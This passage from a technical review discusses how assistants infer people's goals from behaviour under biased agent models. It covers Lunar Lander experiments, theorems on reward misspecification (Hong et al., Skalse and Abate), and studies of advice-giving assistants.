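They first tested the method on simulated agents in a 7-by-7 grid with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move the agent down. An assistant that assumes the agent knows how the controls are scrambled will infer that one pressing "left" wants something lower in the grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover these agents' rewards, but it succeeded once the assistant had learned how the agents believed the controls worked. An assistant that tried to learn the agents' beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than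 chance but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first.

In another simulation, the agent steered a moving object as if inertia didn't exist, so it kept overshooting its target or leaving the area. The method correctly inferred this false belief and enabled the assistant to take the agent more directly to the target.

### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Scrambled controls and missing inertia are errors the experimenters invented, so Reddy and colleagues also tested real people. Nine men and three women played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. After practice, each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with the assistant's help, and the experimenters varied which came first. Each time the player fired a thruster, the assistant estimated what the player expected to happen, then took the action that would come closest to producing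 that result. This didn't require knowing which of nine landing sites the player was aiming for.

People playing alone seemed to underestimate gravity, and often crashed. The assistant best explained their actions as suited to a slower version of the game with weaker forces. With its help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (both p < 0.0001). The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players switched between thrusters faster, at 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep it stable.

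Players also rated their experience on a seven-point scale. Agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which wasn't a significant change. So even without help, players mostly felt that the thrusters responded, but not that the craft did what they intended.

This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that false beliefs were the problem. The study compared the assistant only with no help, not with an assistant based on a different explanation of the crashes. Slow reactions would also make people crash, and their actions would also look more sensible in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. An assistant that only adjusts the thrusters may not need the right explanation,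 but one that tried to teach people about gravity would.

Reddy later tested assistants that correct what people see. In another study with twelve participants, an assistant in a lander game learned to exaggerate the craft's tilt on the screen. Players kept the craft more level with this assistant, possibly because people tend to underestimate tilt. They always played alone first, so practice might explain some of the improvement, although their performance had stayed roughly flat until the assistant began helping.

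The same study directly tested the effect of a wrong agent model in a navigation task. Players had to work out where they were from sightings of nearby objects, but they remembered the locations of only some objects. One assistant assumed that players would draw the same conclusions from each sighting as it would. Another learned from the players' behaviour how they interpreted sightings and gave them more informative ones.

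In more recent work, the assistant corrects a person's false belief by telling her about it. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that estimates where a person thinks objects are and compares this with its own map. A language model then picks out the discrepancies that matter for what she is doing, and the robot notifies her. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models assistants that must also estimate a person's cognitive limits while helping her.

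An assistant can go wrong by ignoring an agent's beliefs, even if they are true. Suppose it shows someone two clips of a chess game and asks which she prefers. In one, a player wins a pawn but ends up in a hopeless position. In the other, the player captures nothing but is about to win. She prefers the second because she expects the player to win. If the assistant assumes that she is judging only what happens in the clips, it may conclude that she dislikes winning pawns. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that this mistake can produce a reward function that conflicts with the person's preferences, even if she is right about what comes next. What the assistant learns also depends on which pairs of clips it shows her.

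### Changing one part of the planning rule

Suppose an agent knows its options and has the facts right. It may still plan badly, or weigh up the results in a strange way. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied errors of this kind by starting from a perfect planner and changing one part at a time. The planner finds out how good each state is by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update:

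V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)], where the sum is over every possible next state s′.

V(s) is the planner's estimate of the total reward it can collect from state s. For each action a, the planner considers every state the action might lead to and adds the reward for getting there to that state's discounted value. It averages these sums, weighted by their probabilities P, and sets V(s) to the highest average among the actions. If every value starts at zero, the first round of updates accounts for one step, the second for two, and so on until the values stop changing.

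Each part of the update corresponds to a different way of going wrong:

- **The maximum.** Replacing it with a Boltzmann-weighted average gives the noisily rational agent that most assistants assume.
- **The probabilities.** Chan and colleagues made some agents optimistic by multiplying the probability of each result by exp(ω × its value) and rescaling. With ω = 3.16, a setting they tested, an even chance of winning 1 or nothing looks like a 96% chance of winning. A negative ω makes the agent pessimistic. Other agents overestimated their control, and treated the likeliest result as if it were certain.
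- **The reward.** Some agents felt large gains and losses less than proportionately, and could feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size.
- **The sum.** Some agents cared more about the best single moment than about the total.
- **The future.** Some agents had a lower γ or discounted hyperbolically. Others stopped updating after a few rounds, so they cared equally about everything within a short horizon and not at all about anything beyond it.

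They tested these agents on 20 randomly generated problems. Each had ten states and two actions, and each action led to one of two states at random. Three states carried rewards, each of which could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward settings. An assistant watched the agent for 3, 15 or 30 steps, then calculated the exact probability of every setting. Because the calculation was exact, any mistake came from the agent model or from ambiguous behaviour.

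The score was the average of −ln(the probability the assistant gave to the true setting), so lower is better. If all 64 settings are equally likely at the start, an assistant that ignores the agent's behaviour scores ln 64, or about 4.16. An assistant that scores higher than this would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

Chan and colleagues used simulated agents because nobody has an independent record of what real people want. An experimenter inferring people's goals from their behaviour or their own reports would have to make assumptions about their biases, and those assumptions are what is being tested. This is a good reason to use simulations, but it means each agent had exactly one bias of a known mathematical form, whereas real people have a mixture.

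### Why the usual assumption can be worse than none

When the assistant assumed that an agent with one of the other biases was Boltzmann-rational, the results were very poor, and sometimes worse than if the assistant had kept its starting probabilities. Using the wrong model hurt the results far more than any difference in how revealing the various biases were. Chan and colleagues found the same problem in a driving simulation.

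In one example, a short-sighted agent on a 5-by-5 grid with two rewards goes to the reward it can see, and the assistant infers that the other can't be worth much more. Some made-up distances show how wrong this inference can be. Suppose a reward of 1 is four steps away and a reward of 4 is seven steps away in the other direction. An agent that looks five steps ahead will go for the 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the near reward is worth 0.96 to the agent and the far one 3.73. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 would choose the near one about once in a trillion times, so an assistant that assumes this model will practically rule out the true rewards after seeing that single choice.

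Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 in this comparison, which probably made the usual assumption look worse than it had to. With β = 0.1, a Boltzmann-rational agent would choose the near reward 43% of the time, so the assistant would learn very little from seeing that choice. An assistant that could lower its estimate of β might avoid the worst mistakes, but only by treating the agent's behaviour as mostly noise, much as the "Optimal" model eventually did with Alice.

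An assistant doesn't need a perfect model of the agent to improve on the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases, allowing for the right type of bias was enough, even when the assistant was wrong about how strong the bias was. It could even be wrong about the type of short-sightedness. Some assistants assumed a low γ when the agent really had a fixed horizon, and others did the reverse. Both did significantly better than assistants that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Their models had the wrong form but captured the most important fact about the agent, which was that distant rewards hardly affected its choices.

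Experiments in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also support using more accurate agent models. The error in the inferred reward consistently fell as the model came closer to the agent's real behaviour. However, a worst-case theorem in the same paper shows that even tiny differences between the two can cause large errors.

### Biases that reveal more than good planning

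If the assistant has the right model, a biased agent can be easier to learn from than a perfect one. Chan and colleagues prove this with a simple case in which an agent chooses between an action worth nothing and one worth θ, a positive whole number. A perfect agent always takes the second action, so an assistant can't learn the size of θ from its behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3. An assistant that watches for long enough can work out θ from how often the agent makes a mistake.

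Short-sighted agents can be informative for a different reason. In the 5-by-5 grid, suppose the distant reward is worth 4 and the assistant wants to know whether the nearby one is worth 1 or nothing. A good planner heads for the distant reward in either case. An agent that looks only five steps ahead goes for the nearby reward if it is worth 1, so its behavior reveals that reward's value.

In the random problems, every bias except the distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one setting where the agent's behaviour revealed more than perfect planning did, provided the assistant knew the bias exactly and saw enough behaviour. After 30 steps, the most revealing agents were optimists with ω = 3.16. But many other settings, especially extreme ones, made the agent harder to learn from, so these results don't show that biased behaviour is usually more informative.

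The driving simulation shows roughly how large the effect is. A driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up her speed, and the assistant tries to infer which of four possible weights she gives to speed. It knows how far ahead she plans. Guessing would score ln 4, or 1.386.

| How far ahead the driver plans | Assistant's score (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the true weight |
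|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between the two cars, however much they cared about speed, so the assistant learned almost nothing about their priorities. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead usually merged too, but those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, and the assistant learned a lot from that.

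Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which resembles the office-supplies example. The idea would need testing on real people, who might not be short-sighted in exactly the way the robot assumes. For a task like driving, they would have to give the demonstration in a simulator.

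## How far a small modelling error can distort the inferred goal

Chan and colleagues' assistants did fairly well with agent models that were only roughly right. Nobody will ever have an exact model of a person, so it matters whether this holds more generally. If a small error in the agent model always led to a small error in the inferred goal, designers could expect steady gains as they improved their models. But a nearly perfect model might be no safer than a crude one if even a slight error could put the inferred goal arbitrarily far off.

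Two groups of researchers have proved theorems about how modelling errors affect the inferred goal, and they seem to disagree. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are optimistic that better models will lead to better inferences. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Most of the disagreement comes from what each group counts as a small modelling error and which goals it allows the agent to have.

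### Measuring the error in a model

Hong and colleagues represent what the agent wants as one or more numbers, written θ, such as the reward for reaching a certain square. The assistant picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its model of the agent. The error in the inferred goal is the squared distance between this θ and the true one.

Two measures of error in the agent model use the KL divergence between the agent's real action probabilities and the model's predictions. The worst-case measure takes the largest divergence in any situation, for any goal the agent might have. The weighted measure considers only the agent's true goal and averages over situations according to how often the agent is in them. Suppose an assistant models a driver perfectly except on icy roads. If she never drives on ice, the weighted error is zero, though the worst-case error may be large.

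### A tiny change that misleads completely

Their first theorem covers tasks where the agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a dial. For any agent model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the worst-case model error, however strict, there is an agent within that limit whose true θ is at least half the width of θ's allowed range away from the θ the assistant infers. The observed actions are also the most likely ones for that agent.

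In one example, the agent picks a number a between 0 and 1, and its reward is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ). If θ is near 0, the agent prefers low numbers, and if θ is near 1, it prefers high ones. The assistant sees the agent make a single choice, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. The agent's real θ is close to 0, but the agent has a bias that makes it a billion times more likely than the assistant's model predicts to pick from a tiny interval next to 1.

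If the interval is half a trillionth wide, the KL divergence is only about 0.006, so the model is nearly right. The probability density is highest in that interval, which is why 1 counts as one of the agent's most likely choices. Yet the agent picks a number in the interval only about 3 times in 10,000. An assistant that watched a hundred choices would see more low numbers than high ones, and probably none in the interval.

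Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their construction puts the agent's bias exactly where the data happen to be, and that the data needn't resemble what the agent usually does. So the theorem shows that a small model error can't by itself guarantee a good inference, but it gives little evidence of how much damage ordinary human biases do.

### When the inferred goal stays close

Their second theorem is more encouraging. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity,

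expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × weighted model error.

Suppose the assistant scores each candidate goal by averaging −ln(the probability the model assigns to each observed action), so that a lower score means a better fit. Strong log-concavity requires the graph of these scores to be shaped like a bowl, and the number c measures how sharply the bowl curves. If c is large, even a goal close to the best one fits noticeably worse, but if c is close to zero, the bottom of the bowl is nearly flat and very different goals fit almost equally well.

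The proof is short when data is unlimited. A candidate goal's score is then a fixed amount plus the KL divergence between the agent's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts for that goal. For the true goal, this divergence is the weighted model error. A divergence is never negative, so the best-fitting candidate's score can be lower than the true goal's by at most this error. The score rises by at least (c/2) × distance² as one moves away from the best-fitting candidate, so the true goal can't be far from it.

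Hong and colleagues prove this differently, and their proof has a gap. In the last step they drop a term as if it were a KL divergence, which can't be negative, but the term compares probabilities under one goal using actions chosen under another. The argument above avoids this. It also needs only the assistant's model to be strongly log-concave, which helps a designer because they can inspect the model but not the agent. Hong and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent's real behaviour is strongly log-concave too.

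The assumption seems natural in simple cases. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found an exception in a grid of only nine squares. From the centre, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. If an assistant often sees the agent go up, either range of θ could explain it, so the assistant's scores for θ have two low points instead of one. A slight error in its model of the agent could then move its estimate of θ from one range to the other.

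The assumption also fails whenever the agent's behaviour doesn't determine its goal. If θ can describe adding 10 to every option, as in the folder tree, the bowl is flat in that direction and c is zero. Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that exactly one θ fits best. They treat ambiguity and misspecification as separate problems.

### Tests on grids and in a landing game

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of error rise and fall together. In three 8-by-4 grids, an agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The assistant knew the waypoint's value and had to infer the goal's, which could be anything from 1 to 4.

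Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, so they took the dangerous route to the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and favoured the waypoint. The assistant assumed both were noisily rational, with correct beliefs and the correct discount rate. As the biases grew stronger, the model error and the error in the inferred reward grew together. The model error predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, misjudging the chance of slipping distorted the inferred reward much faster than in the other grids, but it also distorted the agent's behaviour faster.

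They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, the game that Reddy and colleagues used, when the assistant had to infer where the landing pad was. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly their engines pushed the craft, and others hadn't finished learning to fly.

To include real biases, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version of the game with simpler controls and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. This policy tended to crash before moving far enough sideways, apparently because people didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers then gave the assistant a series of models that mixed the human policy with a nearly perfect one. The more weight a model gave to the human policy, the closer the inferred landing pad was to the real one, and there was no sign of a small model error causing a terrible inference.

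This result is reassuring about these tasks, but the test was easy. Every model in the series lay on a direct path from the near-perfect pilot to the correct model, whereas a designer improving a model by guesswork might fix one bias and introduce another. The imitation also averaged ten people, so the experiment doesn't show how well the assistant would have inferred any one person's goal. And in each task the assistant had to find only a single number within a fixed range, which in the grids limited the error in the inferred reward to at most 2.

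### A distance that ignores irrelevant differences

Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error in a reward function by squared distance. Doubling every reward moves the function a long way but doesn't change how policies rank. If one person values tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0, and another values coffee at 0.01 and tea at 0, their reward functions are very close but rank the drinks in opposite orders.

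They use a distance called STARC instead, which compares how two reward functions rank all possible policies. The calculation first removes two kinds of difference that can't affect the ranking:

- **Potential shaping** gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. Formally, it adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state.
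- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping their average the same. A ticket that pays 2 on heads and nothing on tails is worth as much as one that always pays 1.

The calculation first replaces each reward function with the smallest of the many functions that differ from it only in these ways. It then scales each result to a length of 1, which removes differences like doubling, and takes half the straight-line distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means that the functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in exactly opposite orders. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is at a distance of 0.5 from every function that doesn't.

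Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between two unrelated (orthogonal) reward functions. By their own formula that distance is about 0.71, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. This discrepancy affects how to read their theorems, which state that errors of at least 0.5 are possible.

STARC is useful because the distance it measures is connected to regret. When that distance is small, an assistant that pursues the wrong reward function can lose only a small share of the difference between the best and worst policies, but when it is large, some policies would lose a large share.

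They then define what it means for an agent model to be robust. Suppose the assistant sees the agent's exact policy, as if it had unlimited data, and finds a reward function that would produce this policy under its model. The model is ε-robust to a particular real decision process if every reward function the assistant could infer this way is within ε of the true one. The same bound must hold when the model is correct, and the real process must never produce behaviour that is impossible under the model. These conditions must hold for every goal the agent might have, so a model that fails for even one goal is not ε-robust.

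### Errors that do no harm

By this standard, a wrong β is harmless. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices depend only on β multiplied by the values of its options. If the assistant assumes half the true β, it infers rewards twice as large, and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this is the only error in a Boltzmann-rational model that always preserves the whole ranking. A wrong β is not harmless by Hong and colleagues' measure, because doubling every reward changes θ.

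The result holds only if the assistant can rescale all the rewards together. In the example of one unit now or an item tomorrow, an assistant that knew the discount but assumed a β of 0.5 instead of 2 inferred that the item was worth 0 instead of 3. Multiplying both rewards by four, to 4 for the unit and 12 for the item, would have offset the wrong β harmlessly. But the assistant had fixed the unit at 1, so it could match the agent's choices only by changing the item's value. A wrong β also changed which shortcut the assistant offered in the folder example, where the penalty for a click was fixed.

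Fixed rewards like these are common because assistants often know in advance what some things cost or how long they take. Leaving the unit's value free wouldn't have been enough by itself. With β at 0.5, values of 4 and 12 match the agent's choices between now and tomorrow, but so do 1 and 0. The assistant would also need to see the agent choose between the unit and the item when both arrive tomorrow.

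A Boltzmann-rational model tolerates more error if the assistant needs to know only which policies are best, not how to rank the others. The same paper proves that the model then works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often. An agent that chose the best option 90% of the time and otherwise picked at random would qualify, although no value of β describes it in general. By contrast, a model that assumes the agent always acts perfectly isn't robust to any error.

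The condition that the agent take the best action more often than any other excludes many of the biases that matter. The agent in the now-or-tomorrow example, for instance, doesn't meet it.

### Small changes in behaviour, opposite tastes

Skalse and Abate's first negative result covers every agent model, including the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a small change in the reward function causes only a small change in behaviour. No such model is robust to all departures from its predictions, however tightly their size is limited.

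In the tea and coffee example, a person with β = 1 who values tea at 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite taste chooses it 49.75% of the time. If the first person chooses tea half a percentage point less often than the model predicts, her behaviour looks exactly like the second person's, even though the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1, the largest possible.

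This seems much less alarming in absolute terms, because giving her the wrong drink lowers her reward by only 0.01. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in their longer treatment that the basic proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which people may seldom have. But requiring larger rewards doesn't solve the problem. If both people are thirsty and value any drink at 10, with 0.01 extra for their favourite, their reward functions are large but their choices are still nearly identical.

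The scale of the rewards can also be misleading. Someone who values tea 10 units more than coffee, but chooses so unreliably that her β is 0.001, also picks tea 50.25% of the time. For her, the same misreading loses 10 units of reward. An assistant that sees choices close to 50-50 can't tell from them alone whether the person has a weak preference or chooses unreliably.

### Small errors about time and chance

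The results for the discount rate and for the agent's beliefs about what its actions do are more surprising. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking, but left the question open. A year later, the same researchers proved that it might not. In any environment where actions make a difference, an error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at least 0.5 from the true one.

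Suppose an agent multiplies rewards by 0.95 for each day of delay, when the right figure for judging its interests is 0.97. Someone offers it a deal that costs 9,500 today and pays 10,000 tomorrow. At 0.95, the 10,000 is worth 9,500 today, so the agent is indifferent. At 0.97, it is worth 9,700, so the deal would benefit the agent by 200. The agent is also indifferent to the reverse deal, in which it receives 9,500 today and pays 10,000 tomorrow, but accepting that deal would cost it 200.

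An assistant that doesn't know which deal is on offer sees the same behaviour in both cases. This is an example of potential shaping, because the payments cancel at one discount rate but not at another. A more accurate discount rate doesn't remove the problem, since larger payments can make up for a smaller difference. The two possible goals are exact opposites, so any ranking the assistant infers will be badly wrong in at least one case, at a distance of 0.71 or more from the true goal. In this sense the inferred goal can be unrelated to the true one, although a distance of 0.5 doesn't by itself mean that.

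Errors about chance work in a similar way. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves around a grid that may be slippery. On a slippery floor, trying to go right takes it right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Moves to the left have the opposite rewards. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both functions, so an agent that believes the floor is slippery will behave identically under either. If the floor isn't slippery, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

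Skalse and Abate prove that the same thing can happen with any difference in the probabilities, even one far smaller than that between a slippery floor and a dry one. As with discounting, a smaller difference needs larger rewards to produce the same effect. The effect also requires the reward to depend on where an action happens to lead.

### How both sets of theorems can be true

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount rate causes only a small model error. Their limit on the model error is

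2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference in discount rates) / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and real discount rates. They prove a similar limit for errors about what actions do. The important term is the largest reward. Hong and colleagues treat it as fixed, so their limit shrinks along with the difference in discount rates. Skalse and Abate let it grow without limit.

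In an intermediate case, the agent is offered a deal in which it pays a certain cost today for a payoff tomorrow. The assistant knows the cost and wants to infer the payoff, but it assumes the agent discounts the payoff correctly, when the agent discounts it slightly too much. In every row below, the deal is really worth +1 to the agent, but the agent values it at −1 and accepts it only 27% of the time (with β = 1).

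| Agent's discount rate | Assistant's discount rate | Cost today | True payoff | Inferred payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 96 | 100 | 97.9 |
| 0.959 | 0.961 | 960 | 1,000 | 997.9 |
| 0.9599 | 0.9601 | 9,600 | 10,000 | 9,997.9 |

The error in the discount rate becomes a hundred times smaller from the first row to the last, but the model error stays the same. If the assistant knew the true payoff, it would expect the agent to accept 73% of the time, and the KL divergence between that prediction and the agent's behaviour is 0.46 in every row. When the stakes are high, a numerically tiny error can still have a large effect on behaviour.

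Hong and colleagues' main theorem holds here too. It limits the error in the first row's payoff to about 2.2, using the curvature between the inferred and true payoffs, and the actual error is 2.1. By their measure, the assistant is only about 2% off. By Skalse and Abate's measure, the error is as large as it can be, because the assistant thinks the agent is better off refusing the deal. Both measures are accurate, and which matters more depends on whether the assistant will use its estimate to predict roughly what the payoff is worth or to decide whether the agent should accept.

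The table also shows only bad cases. Suppose the cost is always 96 and the payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. With discount rates of 0.95 and 0.97, the assistant gives the wrong verdict only if the payoff is between about 99.0 and 101.1. This happens about 1% of the time, and the loss is at most 2. With rates of 0.959 and 0.961, it happens about 0.1% of the time, and the loss is at most 0.2. So if the stakes stay the same, a more accurate discount rate steadily reduces the harm, as Hong and colleagues saw in their grids.

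How reassuring this is depends on how often people face close decisions. Sellers tend to set prices near what buyers are willing to pay, so close decisions may be more common than in this example. Decisions that weigh a large cost against a slightly larger benefit, such as buying a house, aren't unusual either.

To adapt their framework to typical cases, Skalse and Abate suggest identifying a set of goals that the agent is very likely to have, such as reasonably simple ones, and checking whether the model is robust for those. If it is, and the assistant looks for its answer within the same set, the inferred goal will be close to the true one with high probability. They also suggest that their standard, which limits the worst possible regret, may be stricter than some uses require.

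Restricting the possible goals can remove the bad cases. If only one step in the task carries any reward, for instance, a wrong discount rate doesn't change which policies are best. Hong and colleagues' tests relied on strong restrictions of this kind, since the assistant already knew everything about the reward except one number. Skalse and Abate criticise them for assuming that only one goal fits the data best, which is seldom true in practice. The criticism is fair for an assistant that starts with no idea what someone wants, but it has less force for one that knows the person is trying to land a spacecraft and needs only to work out where.

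But restricting the goals an assistant considers helps only if the person's true goal is among them. An assistant that considers only simple goals will misread a person whose goal is complicated, no matter how confident it becomes.

### Wrong numbers and wrong forms

These theorems give little support to the idea that parameter errors are mild and structural errors are serious. An agent that usually picks the best option and otherwise chooses at random has a different form from the Boltzmann-rational model, yet the assistant can still learn which policies are best for it. Setting the discount rate at 0.97 instead of 0.95 is a structural error only in a technical sense, but it can reverse the assistant's advice. Even a wrong β, the standard example of a harmless parameter error, does harm once one of the rewards is fixed.

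Even if the assistant could estimate the discount rate, more data might not correct the error. In the first row of the table, a discount rate of 0.95 with a payoff of 100 predicts exactly the same choices as a rate of 0.97 with a payoff of 97.9. To tell them apart, the assistant would need to see the agent make a different kind of choice, such as one with a longer delay.

A better guide to the harm is whether the assistant could mistake the modelling error for a difference in the agent's goal, and whether that difference would alter a decision the assistant has to make. A wrong β rescales every inferred reward, which alters no decision unless some reward is fixed. A wrong discount rate shifts inferred value between today and tomorrow, which affects any decision that trades one against the other. A designer can estimate the possible error by multiplying the payoffs by the uncertainty in the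 discount rate. If the payoffs are around 100 and the rate could be off by 0.02, the assistant shouldn't trust its advice on any deal it thinks is worth between −2 and 2.

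## How wrong predictions become bad help

A wrong guess about what someone wants does no harm until the assistant acts on it, and the harm then depends partly on how the person responds. A bad suggestion may leave her worse off than she would have been without help if she follows it, but it takes only a moment of her attention if she ignores it. So an assistant that gives advice has to predict what she wants and how she will respond, and it uses the same agent model for both predictions.

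### Two ways for the error to get in

De Peuter and Kaski describe the assistant's problem with a formula for what happens after it gives a piece of advice. In words,

P(next state | state, advice) = Σ P(action | state, advice, goal, biases) × P(next state | state, action), where the sum runs over every action the agent could take.

The assistant controls only the advice. The agent chooses the action, and the action changes the world. The first probability in the sum is the agent model. In De Peuter and Kaski's version, the agent picks an action by the Boltzmann-rational rule, then compares it with the advice and switches with probability

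1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ × (value of the advice − value of its own choice))).

The agent compares the two values as it sees them, so a biased agent may turn down good advice. The number β₂ sets how reliably the agent makes this comparison, which is easier than thinking of an action.

The assistant uses the agent model to infer the agent's goal and biases from its past actions, and to predict what the agent will do with the next piece of advice. An error in the model can make either the inference or the prediction wrong.

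Suppose a traveller who loves gardens is planning a day out, and never considers anywhere more than 500 metres from her existing route. The assistant suggests a beautiful garden 800 metres away, and she refuses. If the assistant doesn't know about her habit, it will misjudge her goal by concluding that she is less keen on gardens than it thought, and may stop suggesting nearby ones. Even if it were certain that she loved gardens, it could still misjudge her response and keep suggesting distant ones that she would never accept. An assistant that knew about the habit could first suggest a café halfway to the garden, which would bring the garden within range if she added the café to her route.

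### Planning a day out and running a bakery

De Peuter and Kaski tested their method on 75 simulated travellers, about half of whom had this habit. Each had twelve hours and chose from 100 places to visit, spread over 20 topics. One assistant estimated whether the traveller had the habit, and was right 95% of the time after two interactions. A second assumed nobody had it, and a third assumed everybody did.

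For the first eleven interactions, the choice of assistant made little difference because the interesting places nearby were good choices anyway. After that, the assistant that estimated the habit produced significantly better trips than the other two. Presumably, the one that assumed nobody had the habit wasted suggestions on distant places, and the one that assumed everybody had it failed to suggest them to travellers who would have gone.

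In their other test, De Peuter and Kaski simulated agents deciding how much of three products to make, like a baker who loses money on unsold croissants and loses customers by running out. Some agents expected too much demand and others too little. Each of the 20 runs had 50 decisions.

| Help the agent received | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Advice that assumed the agent expected too little demand | 173.3 |
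| Advice that assumed the agent had no bias | 175.5 |
| Advice that assumed the agent expected too much demand | 179.9 |
| Advice from an assistant that estimated the bias | 185.5 |
| An assistant that knew the agent's goal and made every decision | 187.6 |

Estimating the bias was significantly better than assuming one, but the difference was small. Advice raised the agent's reward by 61.8 when the assistant estimated the bias and by 51.8 when it assumed no bias, so ignoring the bias reduced the benefit by about a sixth.

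The tests involved fairly mild modelling errors. Fixing a bias at zero when it varies between agents is a structural error by the definition used so far, but the assistant otherwise used the same decision rule as the simulated agents. The day-trip assistant also assumed that every traveller had a β of 2, when the true values ranged from 1 to 4, but De Peuter and Kaski report that this didn't affect the quality of its help. They acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when the agent model has the wrong form, and say that a perfect model of a person is unlikely.

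De Peuter and Kaski did test a wrong set of goals, though not on purpose. Their day-trip assistant kept track of only 1,024 combinations of the traveller's interests, spending limits and habits, although the 20 topics alone allow about a million. Late in each trip, it was confident but wrong about the traveller's goal, as the theorems on misspecified learning would predict. Its advice was still useful, and they think this is largely because agents can ignore bad advice, whereas nobody filters an assistant's direct changes to the plan.

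### When the agent can't filter the advice

That protection depends on the agent recognising bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski point out that some biases would lead an agent to accept it. One example is the choice between one unit now and an item tomorrow. The item is worth 3 units to the agent, but the agent counts it as only 0.75 when deciding, so it waits for the item 38% of the time. Without help, the agent averages 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 3 = 1.76 units per choice.

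An assistant that ignores discounting concludes that the agent prefers the single unit. If it makes "now" the default and the agent never bothers to change it, the agent gets 1 unit every time, 0.76 less than it would have got alone. An assistant that understood the discounting would make "tomorrow" the default, and the agent would get 3 units.

The assistant could instead give advice and leave the choice to the agent, and De Peuter and Kaski's switching rule predicts what would happen if it did. In their day-trip test, β₂ was ten times the agent's ordinary β, so β₂ would be 20 here.

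| How the agent responds to help | Average if the assistant favours "now" | Average if it favours "tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps any default | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Compares advice roughly (β₂ = 2) | 1.29 | 2.23 |
| Compares advice carefully (β₂ = 20) | 1.01 | 1.76 |

An agent that compares options carefully does worse with either assistant than one that compares them roughly. It judges the advice by the same discounted values that misled it, so it accepts nearly all the bad advice and rejects nearly all the good. To help this agent, the assistant with the right model has to do something other than recommend an option.

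These figures count the agent's impatience as a bias. If the agent really cares only a quarter as much about tomorrow, the item is worth 0.75 to it, and the agent averages 0.91 without the assistant. Making "now" the default raises that average to 1, so the same assistant helps.

### Good advice that the user only half follows

An assistant can know exactly what someone wants and still leave them worse off. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example with two junctions. At the first, turning left earns 0.5 and ends the task, while turning right leads to the second. There, turning right earns 1 and turning left loses 1.

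The best route is to turn right twice. Without help, an inexperienced user would turn left at the first junction and earn 0.5. If she reached the second junction, she would choose at random.

Suppose the assistant always suggests the best turn and she follows each suggestion with probability α. With probability 1 − α she ignores the first suggestion and earns 0.5. With probability α she follows it and reaches the second junction. There she follows the next suggestion with probability α and earns 1, or chooses at random and earns 0 on average. Her expected reward is therefore

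(1 − α)/2 + α².

Her average is below 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and 0.5. At α = 0.25, she averages 0.44, because the assistant has persuaded her to take a risky position and then usually can't guide her through it. At α = 0.8, she averages 0.74.

A better assistant would suggest turning left unless it expected her to follow at least half its suggestions. Dieckow and Murena prove more generally that if an assistant knows how the user behaves and how often she follows suggestions, and plans around both, its help never leaves her worse off on average than no help would.

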